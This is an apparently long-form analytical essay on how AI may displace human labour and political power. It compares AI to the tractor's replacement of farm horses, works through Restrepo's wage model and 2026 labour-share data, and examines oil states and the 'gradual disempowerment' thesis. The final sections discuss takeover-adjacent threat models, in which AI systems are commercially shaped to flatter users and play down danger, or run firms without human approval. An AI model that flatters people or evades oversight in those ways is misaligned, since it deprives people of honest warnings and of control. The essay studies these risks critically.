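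Machines also help people check one another's proofs. On the day of Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, as Torres recounts, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found in the proof with the help of AI models.

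### Too many papers

Proofs have become easy to produce, and this has made human attention scarce. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of the two editions before 2027. In November 2026, the public list for 2027 showed 1,665, about twice as many, even though the organisers had limited each author to five. The programme committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee therefore made submissions public, with the authors' names, and required a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

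The video is a weak test, since an author can read out an explanation that a model wrote, whereas answers to questions are harder to fake. Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026) reports a proposal from a group of theory faculty. Hiring committees would consider any works from before July 2026 but at most three from then on, and would test how well the candidate understands them. Under that rule, a candidate with thirty machine-written papers would have no advantage over one with three. The rule would also reward people for learning from a machine's proof, whoever had the idea.

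Specialists in formal proof have similar worries about their own work. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support that goal but object to calls to pursue it as fast as possible, because they think rushing would probably cause lasting damage. The unchecked definitions of the sporadic groups suggest one way this could happen. If later theorems build on a library that no expert has read, people may eventually lose track of what those theorems mean.

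Mathematicians can make rules like these because they run the conferences, journals and hiring committees, and decide what counts as a contribution. This control protects their place even where machines prove theorems better than they do. But that protection depends on universities and governments continuing to pay for human understanding when they could have answers without it. Buzzard's funder had asked him for more than a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he had also promised to add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and write a document that helps people explore the modern proof. Both jobs remain, and he doubts that Anthropic will write the document.

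## Work horses: what happens to workers who no longer earn their keep

Universities pay some mathematicians to understand things whether or not anyone needs them to, but most employers pay for results and will buy them from a machine once it is cheaper. Engines have already replaced one large group of workers almost completely, the horses and mules of American farms and cities, and historians can trace the change nearly year by year.

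### From 26 million to three million

In 1910 American farms had more than 24 million horses and mules, three or four to the average farm, according to White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* (2008). They pulled ploughs, planters and reapers, and took people and goods to town. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) puts their peak number at 26.7 million, in 1918.

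City horses were replaced first. The number of horses not kept on farms fell from about 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 by 1925, as trucks took over most deliveries and haulage.

Farm horses lasted longer because early tractors could do only part of their work. The first petrol tractors weighed 10 to 15 tons and could plough, but they couldn't drive among growing crops. Ploughing took so much power that many farmers kept one or two extra horses for it, and those were the first animals a tractor could replace. In 1922 Henry Ford cut the price of his small Fordson tractor from $625 to $395. A few years later International Harvester released the Farmall, which stood high enough to cultivate rows of young corn. After that, farmers had few jobs that only a horse could do.

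| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Tractors on US farms |
|---|---|---|
| 1918 | 26.7 million | |
| 1920 | almost 26 million | 246,000 |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | |
| 1954 | 4.8 million | 4.7 million |
| 1958 | 3.3 million | |

The horse figures after 1918 come from *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the Department of Agriculture. The tractor figures are official ones, taken from Southeast AgNet (2026). By the time tractors matched horses in number, the horses had lost most of their work. In 1956, two thirds of the farms that still used horses worked them fewer than ten days a year. Between 1948 and 1958, about 40 per cent of the horses and mules that left farms were slaughtered for animal food, mostly for dogs and cats.

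Horses and tractors coexisted for decades, partly because of prices. Earlier historians had compared the costs of a tractor and a team of horses and found little difference. Olmstead and Rhode explain that as tractors spread and demand for horses fell, horses became cheaper to buy and feed, which kept them competitive for a while. This was equivalent to a wage cut, and it delayed their replacement but did not prevent it.

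Farmers understood tractors well enough to repair them. Saffo's argument starts from people no longer understanding machines, but a worker can lose their place in the economy even to a machine that everybody understands.

The people on those farms fared much better than the horses. Olmstead and Rhode's estimates imply that farm employment fell from about 13.4 million in 1910 to about 7.1 million in 1960, and that tractors caused roughly a quarter of the fall. White reports that many who left found jobs in factories and services, and estimates that the United States would have been almost 10 per cent poorer in 1955 without the tractor. Unlike horses, farmhands could learn other kinds of work, such as operating a lathe or keeping accounts.

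### Leontief's comparison

The Nobel laureate economist Wassily Leontief doubted that displaced workers would always find other work. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, Leontief (1983) predicted that people's role as "the most important factor in the production process" would shrink as the horse's role in farming had. A year earlier, in a passage reproduced on the economics blog Conversable Economist (2016), he had explained why past experience might mislead. Earlier machines replaced only muscle, so a farmhand could escape them by moving to an office job, but computers were taking over the work of the nervous system, starting with simple mental tasks and moving on to harder ones.

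Leontief (1979) also used horses to show the weakness of a popular statistic, output per worker. Suppose a farm harvests 1,000 tons a year with ten horses, then replaces eight of them with tractors and harvests the same amount. Output per horse rises from 100 tons to 500, and it would be highest when only one horse was left. Rising output per worker is therefore no evidence that an employer needs workers more.

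Computers have not caused mass unemployment in the four decades since Leontief compared workers to horses. That doesn't refute the comparison, because it depends on how much a machine's work costs, and until recently no machine could do most office work at any price.

### The price of an hour

Suppose a machine can do an hour of a person's work equally well for *c* dollars. An employer who can get the machine will not pay the person much more than *c* per hour, so *c* effectively caps the wage. If *c* falls below what the person needs to earn per hour to live, the employer will not offer enough to live on.

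In the following example, *c* starts at $20 and halves every year. The worker needs $5 per hour worked to cover food, housing and other upkeep.

| Year | Highest wage (*c*) | Upkeep | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20.00 | $5 | $15.00 |
| 1 | $10.00 | $5 | $5.00 |
| 2 | $5.00 | $5 | $0 |
| 3 | $2.50 | $5 | −$2.50 |
| 4 | $1.25 | $5 | −$3.75 |

For the first two years, this looks like a series of severe pay cuts, but the worker keeps the job. In the third year, the worker can't afford to do the job.

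Keeping a horse mostly took land and labour. Each horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year. Farmers spent 760 million fewer hours caring for draft animals in 1944 than around 1920, a reduction nearly as large as the one from faster field work.

The example depends on upkeep staying at $5, but cheap machine labour should also make food and housing cheaper. If upkeep fell by a fifth each year, the wage would still drop below it, but nearly a year later. If upkeep halved every year along with *c*, the wage would always be four times upkeep. The danger therefore comes from anything people need that machines can't make cheaper. Land is the obvious candidate, because every house needs it and machines can't build it.

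### Restrepo's model

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also advises the AI company Anthropic, models what happens to wages across a whole economy in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that AI can do every kind of valuable work if given enough computing power, or *compute*, and that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit.

1. Work is of two kinds. *Bottleneck* work is essential to growth: output can't keep rising unless there is more of this work or its value rises without limit. Restrepo's likely examples include producing energy, growing food and advancing science. *Supplementary* work can stay at a fixed amount while the economy grows, without becoming ever more expensive. Here he suggests crafts, hospitality and customer support, and perhaps academic economics.
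2. Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. If only people could do one such job, the rest of the economy would outgrow it, and its price would climb until using compute for it paid off.
3. Human work then adds to compute instead of multiplying its value. Leaving aside supplementary work that only people do, output is *Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*). Here *Q* is the supply of compute, *H* is the compute it would take to replace everyone's work, and *A* is the output from one unit of compute.
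4. A person's wage is *A* times the compute needed to replace that person at the hardest task they can do. People who do supplementary work that machines leave alone earn less than this, because at a higher wage it would pay to automate them.
5. Labour's share of income is *H*/(*Q* + *H*). As *Q* grows and *H* stays the same, the share tends to zero.

Some invented numbers show how the last step works. Let *A* be 1 and *H* be 100.

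| Compute (*Q*) | Output | Total wages | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Nobody's pay falls in this table. Output grows fiftyfold and all the growth goes to the owners of compute.

Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, that all the world's computers can manage about 10²¹, and that they might eventually reach 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains would then supply less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total. Today, by the same figures, human brains together perform at least 80,000 times as many operations as computers do, which would put the limit a long way off. But the brain is a poor guide to how much computing it takes to replace a person. A pocket calculator does arithmetic with a minute fraction of the operations in an accountant's head. If other work is similar, *H* is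 much smaller than the brain estimates suggest, and wages are lower too.

### A zone without AI

Restrepo also argues that total wages will be at least as high as they were before AI, which seems to contradict the $20 example. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI, they would produce what they produced before AI. If that were more than they earn outside the zone, the economy would gain from the move. But in a competitive market production is already as efficient as it can be, so they must earn at least that much outside the zone. The argument covers only the total, so workers with particular skills can still lose.

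The argument also assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce inputs. Restrepo concedes that it fails if other inputs are scarce too, because the zone would have to bid for them against a much richer economy. He expects the damage to be limited, because AI should help expand the supply of inputs such as land and energy.

In 1915 farmers and other owners used 93 million acres of American cropland to feed horses and mules. By 1960 the figure had fallen to 5 million, because landowners had found more profitable uses for the rest. The horses could not move to an area without tractors and live as before, because they owned no land. Restrepo points out that people do own land, and that even if land were scarce, wages and rents together would still rise. However, people who own no land would not receive any of the rents.

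How wages reach their final level depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, machines take over tasks gradually and workers have time to move to other work. If compute is plentiful but nobody has written a program that can do the task, the change is abrupt once somebody does. Workers with the last skill that nobody can automate may earn a large premium, because everything else depends on them, and lose it as soon as the program is written, so a high and rising wage can be a sign that a job is about to disappear.

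### Comparative advantage

Economists often answer the horse comparison with David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which says that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, describe a version of this argument in which AI systems might gain from trading with people, as people might from trading with ants, because even a superior machine's time has other uses.

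Suppose that in an hour a machine can check 10 contracts or answer 20 calls, while a person can check 1 contract or answer 10 calls. The machine is faster at both. But it takes half an hour to answer 10 calls, and in that time it could have checked 5 contracts. The person gives up only 1 contract to answer the same calls. The machine should therefore check contracts while the person answers the phone.

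This is correct, but it doesn't settle what the person earns. An hour of the person's work on the phone saves half an hour of machine time, which is worth $20 if machine time costs $40 an hour, $5 if it costs $10, and $1 if it costs $2. The person has the same comparative advantage at every price, but can't live on $1 an hour. Comparative advantage supports a decent wage only while computing power is scarce enough to be expensive. Horses had a comparative advantage too, and in the 1950s they still pulled planters and cultivators on small farms that couldn't justify a tractor.

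Restrepo also objects that such a division of labour wouldn't last in a growing economy. If people did all of one kind of bottleneck work and machines did the rest, the supply of everything else would grow while the people's part stayed fixed. The owners of compute would eventually put some of it to work on the phones as well. Ricardo's theory allows for this. When one trading partner is far larger than the other, the large one produces both goods, and its costs set the price at which the small one sells.

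### What people own

Horses owned nothing and had no vote, but the Horse Association of America campaigned for their use. It claimed that tractors had caused many of the farm bankruptcies of the early 1920s by making farmers buy power and fuel they had once produced themselves.

People can own the machines that replace them. If 100 people in the table of invented numbers above share the wages equally and also own equal shares of the compute, each person's income rises from 2 to 100, with wages staying at 1. Someone who owns no compute has an income of 1 throughout, even though society as a whole has become fifty times richer and may have bid up the price of land.

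Ownership today is closer to the second case for many people. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says the economy is rewarding capital ownership over labor* that most Americans don't own enough capital to benefit from the shift away from wages. The economist Jared Bernstein notes in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* that the bottom half of Americans own no shares.

Restrepo suggests either paying everyone a universal income out of the gains or treating compute as a public resource, like land or minerals, and distributing the proceeds. Both require a willing government. Voters can demand these policies, but a government that no longer needs their work or taxes may not listen, a problem already seen in some oil states.

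### Chess and the wish for a human

People also pay for human work because a human does it. Chess is a useful test of this because machines have already overtaken people at it. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997.

For some years after that, a person with a computer could still beat a computer playing alone. In 2005 two American amateurs using ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and programs, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were good at deciding which positions to examine and which program to trust. As programs improved, people had less to add, and by the late 2010s it was hard to find evidence that a human partner still helped. Nobody can date the change exactly, because such tournaments were rare. The partnership seems to have lasted between ten and twenty years, close to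 Licklider's guess of 15 for people and computers in general.

Chess has thrived. Chess.com, the largest playing site, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022. Accounts outnumber active players, as they did on Moltbook, but activity grew enough to overload the site's servers. The 2024 world championship match had a prize fund of $2.5 million. Spectators often watch with a program's evaluation displayed beside the board, so they can see a blunder before the champion notices it. Very few people watch matches between programs, although the standard of play is far higher.

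Chess doesn't employ many people, though. Millions can watch the same game, so a few stars earn most of the money, and most players pay to compete or play for nothing. Nursing, teaching and cutting hair could support far more workers if customers insisted on a person, because each worker can serve only a few customers at a time.

Restrepo thinks that people mostly wouldn't choose a human over a machine that does the job as well. He asks readers to imagine an AI therapist that equals the best in the world, never tires and knows the patient perfectly, and doubts that patients would still choose a human. In his model, the human touch is an advantage that machines can overcome with enough compute. That may be right about medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but it is wrong about chess, because no amount of compute can make a program's game a contest between two people.

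The difference could decide what happens to labour's share. If people always spend a tenth of their income on things only a human can provide, labour's share can never fall below 10 per cent, and when output reaches 10,000 in the earlier table, wages are at least 1,000 instead of 100. Wages for that kind of work have no ceiling, because there is no machine price to set one. So the forecast of a vanishing share depends on a guess about what people will want when they are much richer. Restrepo's guess is reasonable, but the chess audience is evidence against it.

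Horses have had a revival of this kind. Kilby, in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (2007), describes fifty years of growth, to about ten million animals. Olmstead and Rhode cite a government survey that found only 5.3 million in 1999, so the population has recovered to somewhere between a fifth and two fifths of its peak on farms. Machines still do the ploughing, but Americans became rich enough to keep horses for pleasure, and the owners now decide how many there will be.

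Even people with a secure income might miss being needed. Restrepo's title refers to this loss. If half of all workers stopped today, he writes, the economy would collapse, but in the world of his model "we would not be missed". Dunsany had a similar worry about people who no longer fit into the scheme of things.

### Workers' share in 2026

Pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Gross domestic income is the total earned in the economy, including profits. If the figure holds, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half of it.

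A narrower measure of workers' share of income, which covers businesses outside farming and counts part of what the self-employed earn as pay, shows the same trend. It fell from 66.2 per cent in late 1960 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*) to a record low of 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*).

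Pay can rise even while labour's share falls. By Bernstein's rule, the percentage change in labour's share is the growth of pay, minus inflation, minus the growth of output per hour. If pay rises by 4 per cent, prices by 3 and output per hour by 2, workers can buy 1 per cent more, but their share falls by 1 per cent, for example from 50 to 49.5 per cent. Something like this has happened since the end of 2019. Bernstein quotes figures showing that hourly wages rose by 3 per cent after inflation while profits rose by 50 per cent.

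Workers' share of American income has moved in the direction Restrepo's model predicts, but much of the fall came too early for AI to be the cause. The share dropped sharply between the late 1990s and the mid-2000s, held steady for about a decade, and began falling again after the pandemic. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the economist Gregory Daco, who thinks that even the recent productivity gains predate AI.

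Economists have proposed several other causes:

- *Tax.* Many business owners have changed their firms' legal form so that they can take their earnings as profit instead of salary. Bernstein cites work by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick that attributes about a third of the decline to this relabelling. Those owners are not losing income to machines.
- *The business cycle.* Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), from the New York Fed, finds that the share usually falls during a recovery, and that the latest drop resembles those after earlier recessions. It happened within industries, and a shift of business towards industries that employ fewer people explains little or none of it.
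- *Market power.* Firms with few competitors can raise prices without raising pay. The Boston Fed's *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* (2026) finds limited evidence for this as a separate cause. It finds better evidence that technology played some part, and allows that technology may have given some firms their market power.
- *Trade and bargaining.* An earlier Boston Fed paper, *Productivity Improvements and Markup Normalization Can Support Further Wage Gains*, lists competition from China and the weaker bargaining position of workers among the possible causes of the longer decline.

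"Technology" in these studies includes everything from warehouse robots to accounting software, so they can't isolate the effect of language models. AI has probably contributed to the fall in workers' share of income by 2026, but nobody has shown how much. Even with detailed national accounts, economists can't say exactly why the share is falling. Like the Flash Crash, the decline is poorly understood, though it is slower and more ordinary.

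Employment has held up better than the share. In a February speech, *What will artificial intelligence mean for the labor market and the economy?* (2026), Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said that the job market had slowed through the previous summer and was stabilising. According to HR Grapevine's *'Jobless boom'* (2026), he also said that current indicators pointed to a gradual spread of AI through workplaces, but that one of three possible outcomes was a "jobless boom", in which productivity rises and many people become "essentially unemployable". In early December, International Business Times reported that weekly claims for unemployment benefit had fallen to their lowest in decades.

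Those claims count people who have lost jobs. They would not include the effect of a firm that keeps its staff but stops recruiting, so they are a poor guide to the prospects of people looking for a first job. A gradual start is also weak evidence about the later pace of decline. American farms lost about 3 per cent of their horses and mules a year between 1920 and 1940, and in 1940 they still had more than half as many as in 1920. Between 1950 and 1958 they lost about 10 per cent a year.

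## Oil states: do governments serve people they do not need?

Restrepo's remedies for lost wages depend on a government willing to share the gains from AI. Governments have served their citizens partly because citizens could vote them out, and partly because they needed citizens to work, pay taxes and fight. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a condensed version of a paper from that January, argue that AI could remove governments' need for their citizens, and that voting might not achieve much without that need. In this process, which they call *gradual disempowerment*, people lose the practical ability to influence the institutions that govern their lives, even if no machine seizes power.

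Their argument makes six claims.

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. Two things keep them in line: deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and their need for human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work instead, both of these weaken.
4. Economies, cultures and states already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
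5. Trouble in one spreads to the others. A company that has grown rich without workers can spend its money on changing the law.
6. If all of them drift far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence events, and may not even be able to feed themselves.

The second claim matters most. In an economy, shoppers can refuse to buy a bad product, but firms also have to pay workers enough to live on, whether or not anyone cares about their welfare. In a culture, people can reject an idea, but an idea that is bad enough for its believers also tends to die out with them. The Shakers, an American sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have only a handful now. Machines could keep spreading such an idea after the last believer had died. A government has to win elections, but it also needs people to collect taxes, keep records and carry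 guns, and any of them can refuse.

The third claim is less obvious, because AI doesn't take away anyone's ballot. But deliberate acts such as voting and striking get much of their power from the fact that governments and companies need the people who take part. A strike works because production stops, and a boycott works because customers have wages they can refuse to spend. A government that ignored an election result would need officials and soldiers willing to go along with it.

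Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. People who are relatively disempowered may prosper while their influence shrinks, like workers whose pay holds steady while the economy grows fiftyfold. Absolute disempowerment means being unable to meet basic needs, as horses were in the 1950s.

Several governments have relied on oil income for decades. Since no government relies on income from AI yet, these oil states are the nearest real test of whether a state looks after people whose work it doesn't need.

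### Money without taxpayers

In economics, *rent* is the income from owning something scarce, minus the cost of supplying it. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to produce and sells for $70, the rent is $60. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) credits Hussein Mahdavy with the modern idea of a *rentier state*, one that receives large rents from abroad. Hazem Beblawi later added that the government must receive the rents directly, and that only a few people generate them while most only distribute or spend them.

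Political scientists have several explanations for why oil states are rarely democratic. A government with oil money can avoid taxing people, who then have less reason to ask how it spends its revenue. It can also buy off critics with jobs and favours, or pay for a larger security force. And because the oil industry employs few people, a country can grow rich without the factories and offices where workers gain specialised skills and learn to organise.

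The explanation about tax comes from the history of England and France, where rulers who wanted more revenue faced demands for representation. John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes, doubted that it applied to the Middle East, where heavy taxes had led to revolts but not to pressure for democracy. Events in Saudi Arabia have since given his view some support. After oil prices fell in 2014, the government ran a deficit of almost $100 billion in 2015, according to Lit Hub's *From Lagos to Calgary, the Resource Curse Condemns Nations to Corruption*. It introduced a 5 per cent sales tax in 2018 and tripled it in 2020, and Saudis still have no elected national parliament.

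### Ross's test

Ross tested the link between oil and dictatorship with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He scored each country's government from 0 to 10 (most democratic) and measured the country's dependence on oil as fuel exports divided by GDP. He estimated how strongly this ratio predicted the score five years later, allowing for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and the country's earlier score.

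Each percentage point of GDP in fuel exports lowered the predicted score by about 0.035, so Kuwait, at 46 per cent, would lose about one and a half points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. That fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of the money goes to growers instead of the government.

Oil did less harm in richer countries. Ross considered a country of 20 million people that discovers enough oil to export $10 billion worth a year. The country would lose 0.93 points if its initial income were $800 a head, but only 0.16 if it were $8,000.

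Ross had less success explaining the effect. If oil harms democracy by making taxes unnecessary, controlling for taxes should remove much of oil's apparent effect, but it reduced the effect by only 17 per cent. Controlling for government spending reduced it by 7 per cent, and controlling for military spending by 6 per cent. Ross called these results suggestive because the data were incomplete, but they leave most of the effect unexplained.

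A more serious difficulty is that Kuwait differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. When Ross added a separate control for the seven states of the Arabian Peninsula, his estimate of oil's effect fell by about 60 per cent. A stricter method, *country fixed effects*, removes every permanent difference between countries by comparing each country only with itself at other times. Ross reports in a footnote that with this method the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

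### Two centuries of data

Haber and Menaldo made that stricter comparison central to *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They assembled data going back to 1800 and found no sign that oil or minerals kept countries from becoming democratic. They judged that 45 of 53 countries that relied on such resources had either benefited politically or been unaffected.

They also argued that earlier researchers might have confused cause and effect, because bad government can make a country dependent on oil. Suppose two countries each export $10 billion of oil. One has a GDP of $200 billion, so oil exports are 5 per cent of it. In the other, bad government has ruined the other industries and GDP is only $20 billion, so the figure is 50 per cent. The second country looks ten times as dependent on oil, although both export the same amount.

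Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and made two objections. The first was that although most of the 53 countries had become somewhat more democratic, countries without oil had moved further, so oil may still have held the 53 back.

The other objection was about timing. In 1949 only four countries produced oil worth at least $100 per inhabitant in today's terms, compared with 49 in 2006. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took most of the rent in poorer countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies, just as prices soared. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the producers' rate. The result held when Andersen and Ross controlled for constant differences between countries.

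This reply is persuasive. It supports the idea behind the rentier state, because oil seems to have done little harm to democracy until governments received the money. One doubt is that many of the countries that became democratic after 1980 had belonged to the Soviet bloc, whose collapse had little to do with which members had oil. Including those countries would make oil producers elsewhere look worse by comparison.

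Oil doesn't have the same effect everywhere, either. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbours. Dunning argues that where a few families own most of the wealth, they fear democracy because voters might tax them, and that oil money lets a government help the poor without taxing those families.

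The best-supported conclusion is that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Ross reached it in a later review, which Climate Diplomacy's *The Politics of the Resource Curse* summarises. There is much less evidence that oil turns established democracies into dictatorships.

### Norway, Alaska and Kuwait

Norway had been a parliamentary democracy for generations when it found its first large oil field in 1969. The government puts its oil revenue into a fund, publishes what the fund owns, and normally spends only about as much as it expects the investments to earn. Fuel exports were about 13 per cent of GDP in 1995, and Norwegians still pay high taxes on their wages and purchases. Norway is often and rightly cited as proof that a country can be rich in oil and democratic, but its government still needs its people, so it doesn't show that a state will serve people it doesn't need.

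Alaska is closer to what might happen if governments shared the income from machines. The state abolished its income tax in 1980, and since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built from oil revenue. In 2016, after oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and each recipient got $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no automatic right to the rest. The size of the dividend has been a leading issue in state elections since.

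Alaskans can therefore defend a payment they didn't work for, but they have to win the argument again each year. They also have the protection of a federation that taxes their wages and whose courts uphold their right to vote, so we can't tell from Alaska what an independent state would do.

Kuwait relied on fuel exports for 46 per cent of its GDP in 1995. Before it exported oil, the ruling family needed money from the country's merchants, who in 1938 made the ruler accept an elected council that lasted only months. Jill Crystal found that oil made the government less accountable to those merchants. Kuwaitis now pay no income tax, most who have jobs work for the state, and foreigners, who cannot vote, do most of the other work.

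Kuwait has had an elected parliament since 1963, with more power than most in the region, but its rulers suspended it in 1976, 1986 and 2024. Kuwaiti law also forbids officials to disclose what the country's sovereign wealth fund owns, whereas Norwegians can look up every company their fund has invested in.

Most Kuwaiti citizens live well, so their disempowerment is relative. In Ross's figures, Nigeria depended on fuel exports almost as much, at 45 per cent of GDP, but it had far more people to share the money, and much of its population was poor. A government's dependence on oil may help explain how much power its people have, but it does little to explain whether they have enough to eat.

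Kuwait also shows what can happen when rulers need their people again. Iraq invaded in August 1990, four years after the second suspension of parliament, and the ruling family fled to Saudi Arabia. That October, the family met leading Kuwaitis there, including members of the opposition, and promised to restore parliamentary government in return for their support. Kuwait held elections in 1992. The foreign governments whose armies had freed the country also wanted elections, but the timing is hard to explain without the ruling family's need for its citizens' support.

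### Soldiers, officials and buyers

A ruler can pay soldiers and officials with oil money but still depends on them to carry out orders. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government, an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Officials can also delay an order, leak it or resign. Even a ruler with unlimited oil money has to keep enough of these people loyal, and most of them have families among the public.

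Oil states also need foreign buyers. Their revenue comes from people abroad who drive cars and work in factories, and it falls when those people buy less. Other governments can also put pressure on an oil state or shelter its exiles, and in 1991 a coalition of them sent armies to free Kuwait from Iraqi occupation.

AI might replace soldiers, officials and buyers. Armed drones could do some of the work of soldiers, and software could assess taxes and process permits. Buyers are the hardest to replace, because most production ultimately serves people. But a government could spend its income on weapons and data centres, and companies run by AI systems could sell energy and computer chips to one another. If this happened in most countries, few governments would be left that needed their own people and might help people elsewhere. The evidence from oil probably understates this danger, because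 no oil state has been able to do without people altogether.

Other differences are more encouraging, at least for some countries. Oil revenue goes straight to governments that own the oil, while AI revenue goes first to companies. A government that taxes those companies has to bargain with them, which may limit its power, but this bargaining does nothing for citizens who own no shares. Countries without large AI companies could be worse off, because they would lose wage taxes and have little else to tax.

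AI could also make generosity much cheaper for governments. If wages shrank to 1 per cent of output, as in the earlier table of invented numbers, a government could double every worker's income for another 1 per cent of output. Even rulers who care little about the public might pay that to avoid trouble. But people who live on such a payment would still be in the position of Kuwaitis rather than Norwegians.

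### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that once AI can do nearly all valuable work, governments and companies will lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people, much as some resource-rich states neglect their citizens.

Drago and Laine expect this to begin inside large firms, through what they call "pyramid replacement". Suppose an AI system can do a junior analyst's job for $10,000 a year, at least 80 per cent less than the analyst costs. Most firms would begin by hiring fewer juniors. As the systems improved, firms would stop hiring juniors entirely, then lay off the existing ones, and then their managers. Eventually only the top executives would be left, and a few boards might replace even them. Drago and Laine call the last stage their most speculative. The early stages matter for power as well as income, because people without money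 or connections have risen to run institutions by starting in junior jobs.

Drago and Laine think people can still prevent this and propose three remedies:

- *Make the world harder to attack.* Better defences against AI catastrophes would give governments less reason to put AI under central control.
- *Spread AI widely.* Developers should build AI that makes people more productive, and later AI that answers to individual users.
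- *Strengthen democratic institutions*, so that they stay tied to people's needs when the economic incentive has gone.

The second remedy, AI that helps people do their jobs, may not last, just as the partnership between people and computers in chess did not. If other work goes the same way, this kind of AI will only delay the loss of bargaining power, and people will have to rely mostly on democratic institutions for protection. Norway's experience suggests that it helps to have strong institutions before the oil money arrives.

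### Who would lose power?

The most detailed criticism of gradual disempowerment is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper. It accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that they would still own capital. If machines did all the work, the income would go to their owners, who are people. If AI systems somehow earned wages of their own, governments could tax them. On this view, a small group of people would probably become extremely powerful. The notes estimate that everyone losing power, even though AI systems do what people want, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI systems with the wrong aims.

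David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, has answered with the example of the English aristocracy. Aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet they mostly missed out on the enormous new source of wealth it created. Owning the old economy therefore doesn't guarantee a large share of the new one. But the aristocrats did not starve, and they lost influence to industrialists, who were also people, so their disempowerment was only relative.

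The oil states also fit the critic's version better. Their citizens have often lost influence, but their rulers have not, and nothing about oil gives reason to expect that the Kuwaiti royal family, for example, will lose its influence too. For anyone outside the ruling group, it makes little practical difference whether a few people hold power or nobody does.

### Would faithful machines warn people?

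The notes also argue that honest AI systems would help people resist. If AI did what its users wanted, the leaders of the main countries and AI companies could ask it whether they were about to lose control. These leaders are few enough to reach an agreement, and AI could help them do it. Ordinary citizens could each have an AI system that represented their political interests. Because the process would be gradual, people would also have time to study it and respond.

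One contributor to *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* says that gradual disempowerment is exactly the kind of problem that corrigible AI addresses. Corrigible AI lets people correct it or switch it off. An opposing opinion in the same discussion is that people close to AI development already deceive themselves about how much control each of them has.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI system faithful to its designers' intentions is not enough, because institutions compete with each other. A firm whose AI waits for human approval may lose business to one whose AI doesn't, and an honest warning from the AI won't change that. According to the notes, though, an owner can let an AI system earn money without supervision and still keep the profits.

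That reply works for a shareholder, who mostly wants the money, but less well for a voter or a general, who stands to lose the power to decide. An army that lets machines choose its targets to keep up with an enemy has given up that power, and no profit can restore it. Faithful AI would make the drift easier to see, but people would still have to agree to slow down, and some would gain by refusing.

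The notes describe how the warning might fail even if nobody builds a hostile machine. Firms could sell AI that flatters people and plays down the danger, and customers could come to prefer it. People who still wanted the truth would be a shrinking minority, and others would take their warnings as insults.

The critic also asks why handing decisions to AI should be bad, since people are often selfish and incompetent. Krook (2025) answers in *When Autonomy Breaks* that even if AI always acted in people's interests, people would be like adults under a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes their decisions, and would gradually lose the skills to decide for themselves. Krook assumes that nothing can make up for lost autonomy, which is too strong, because people happily leave decisions to surgeons and pilots.

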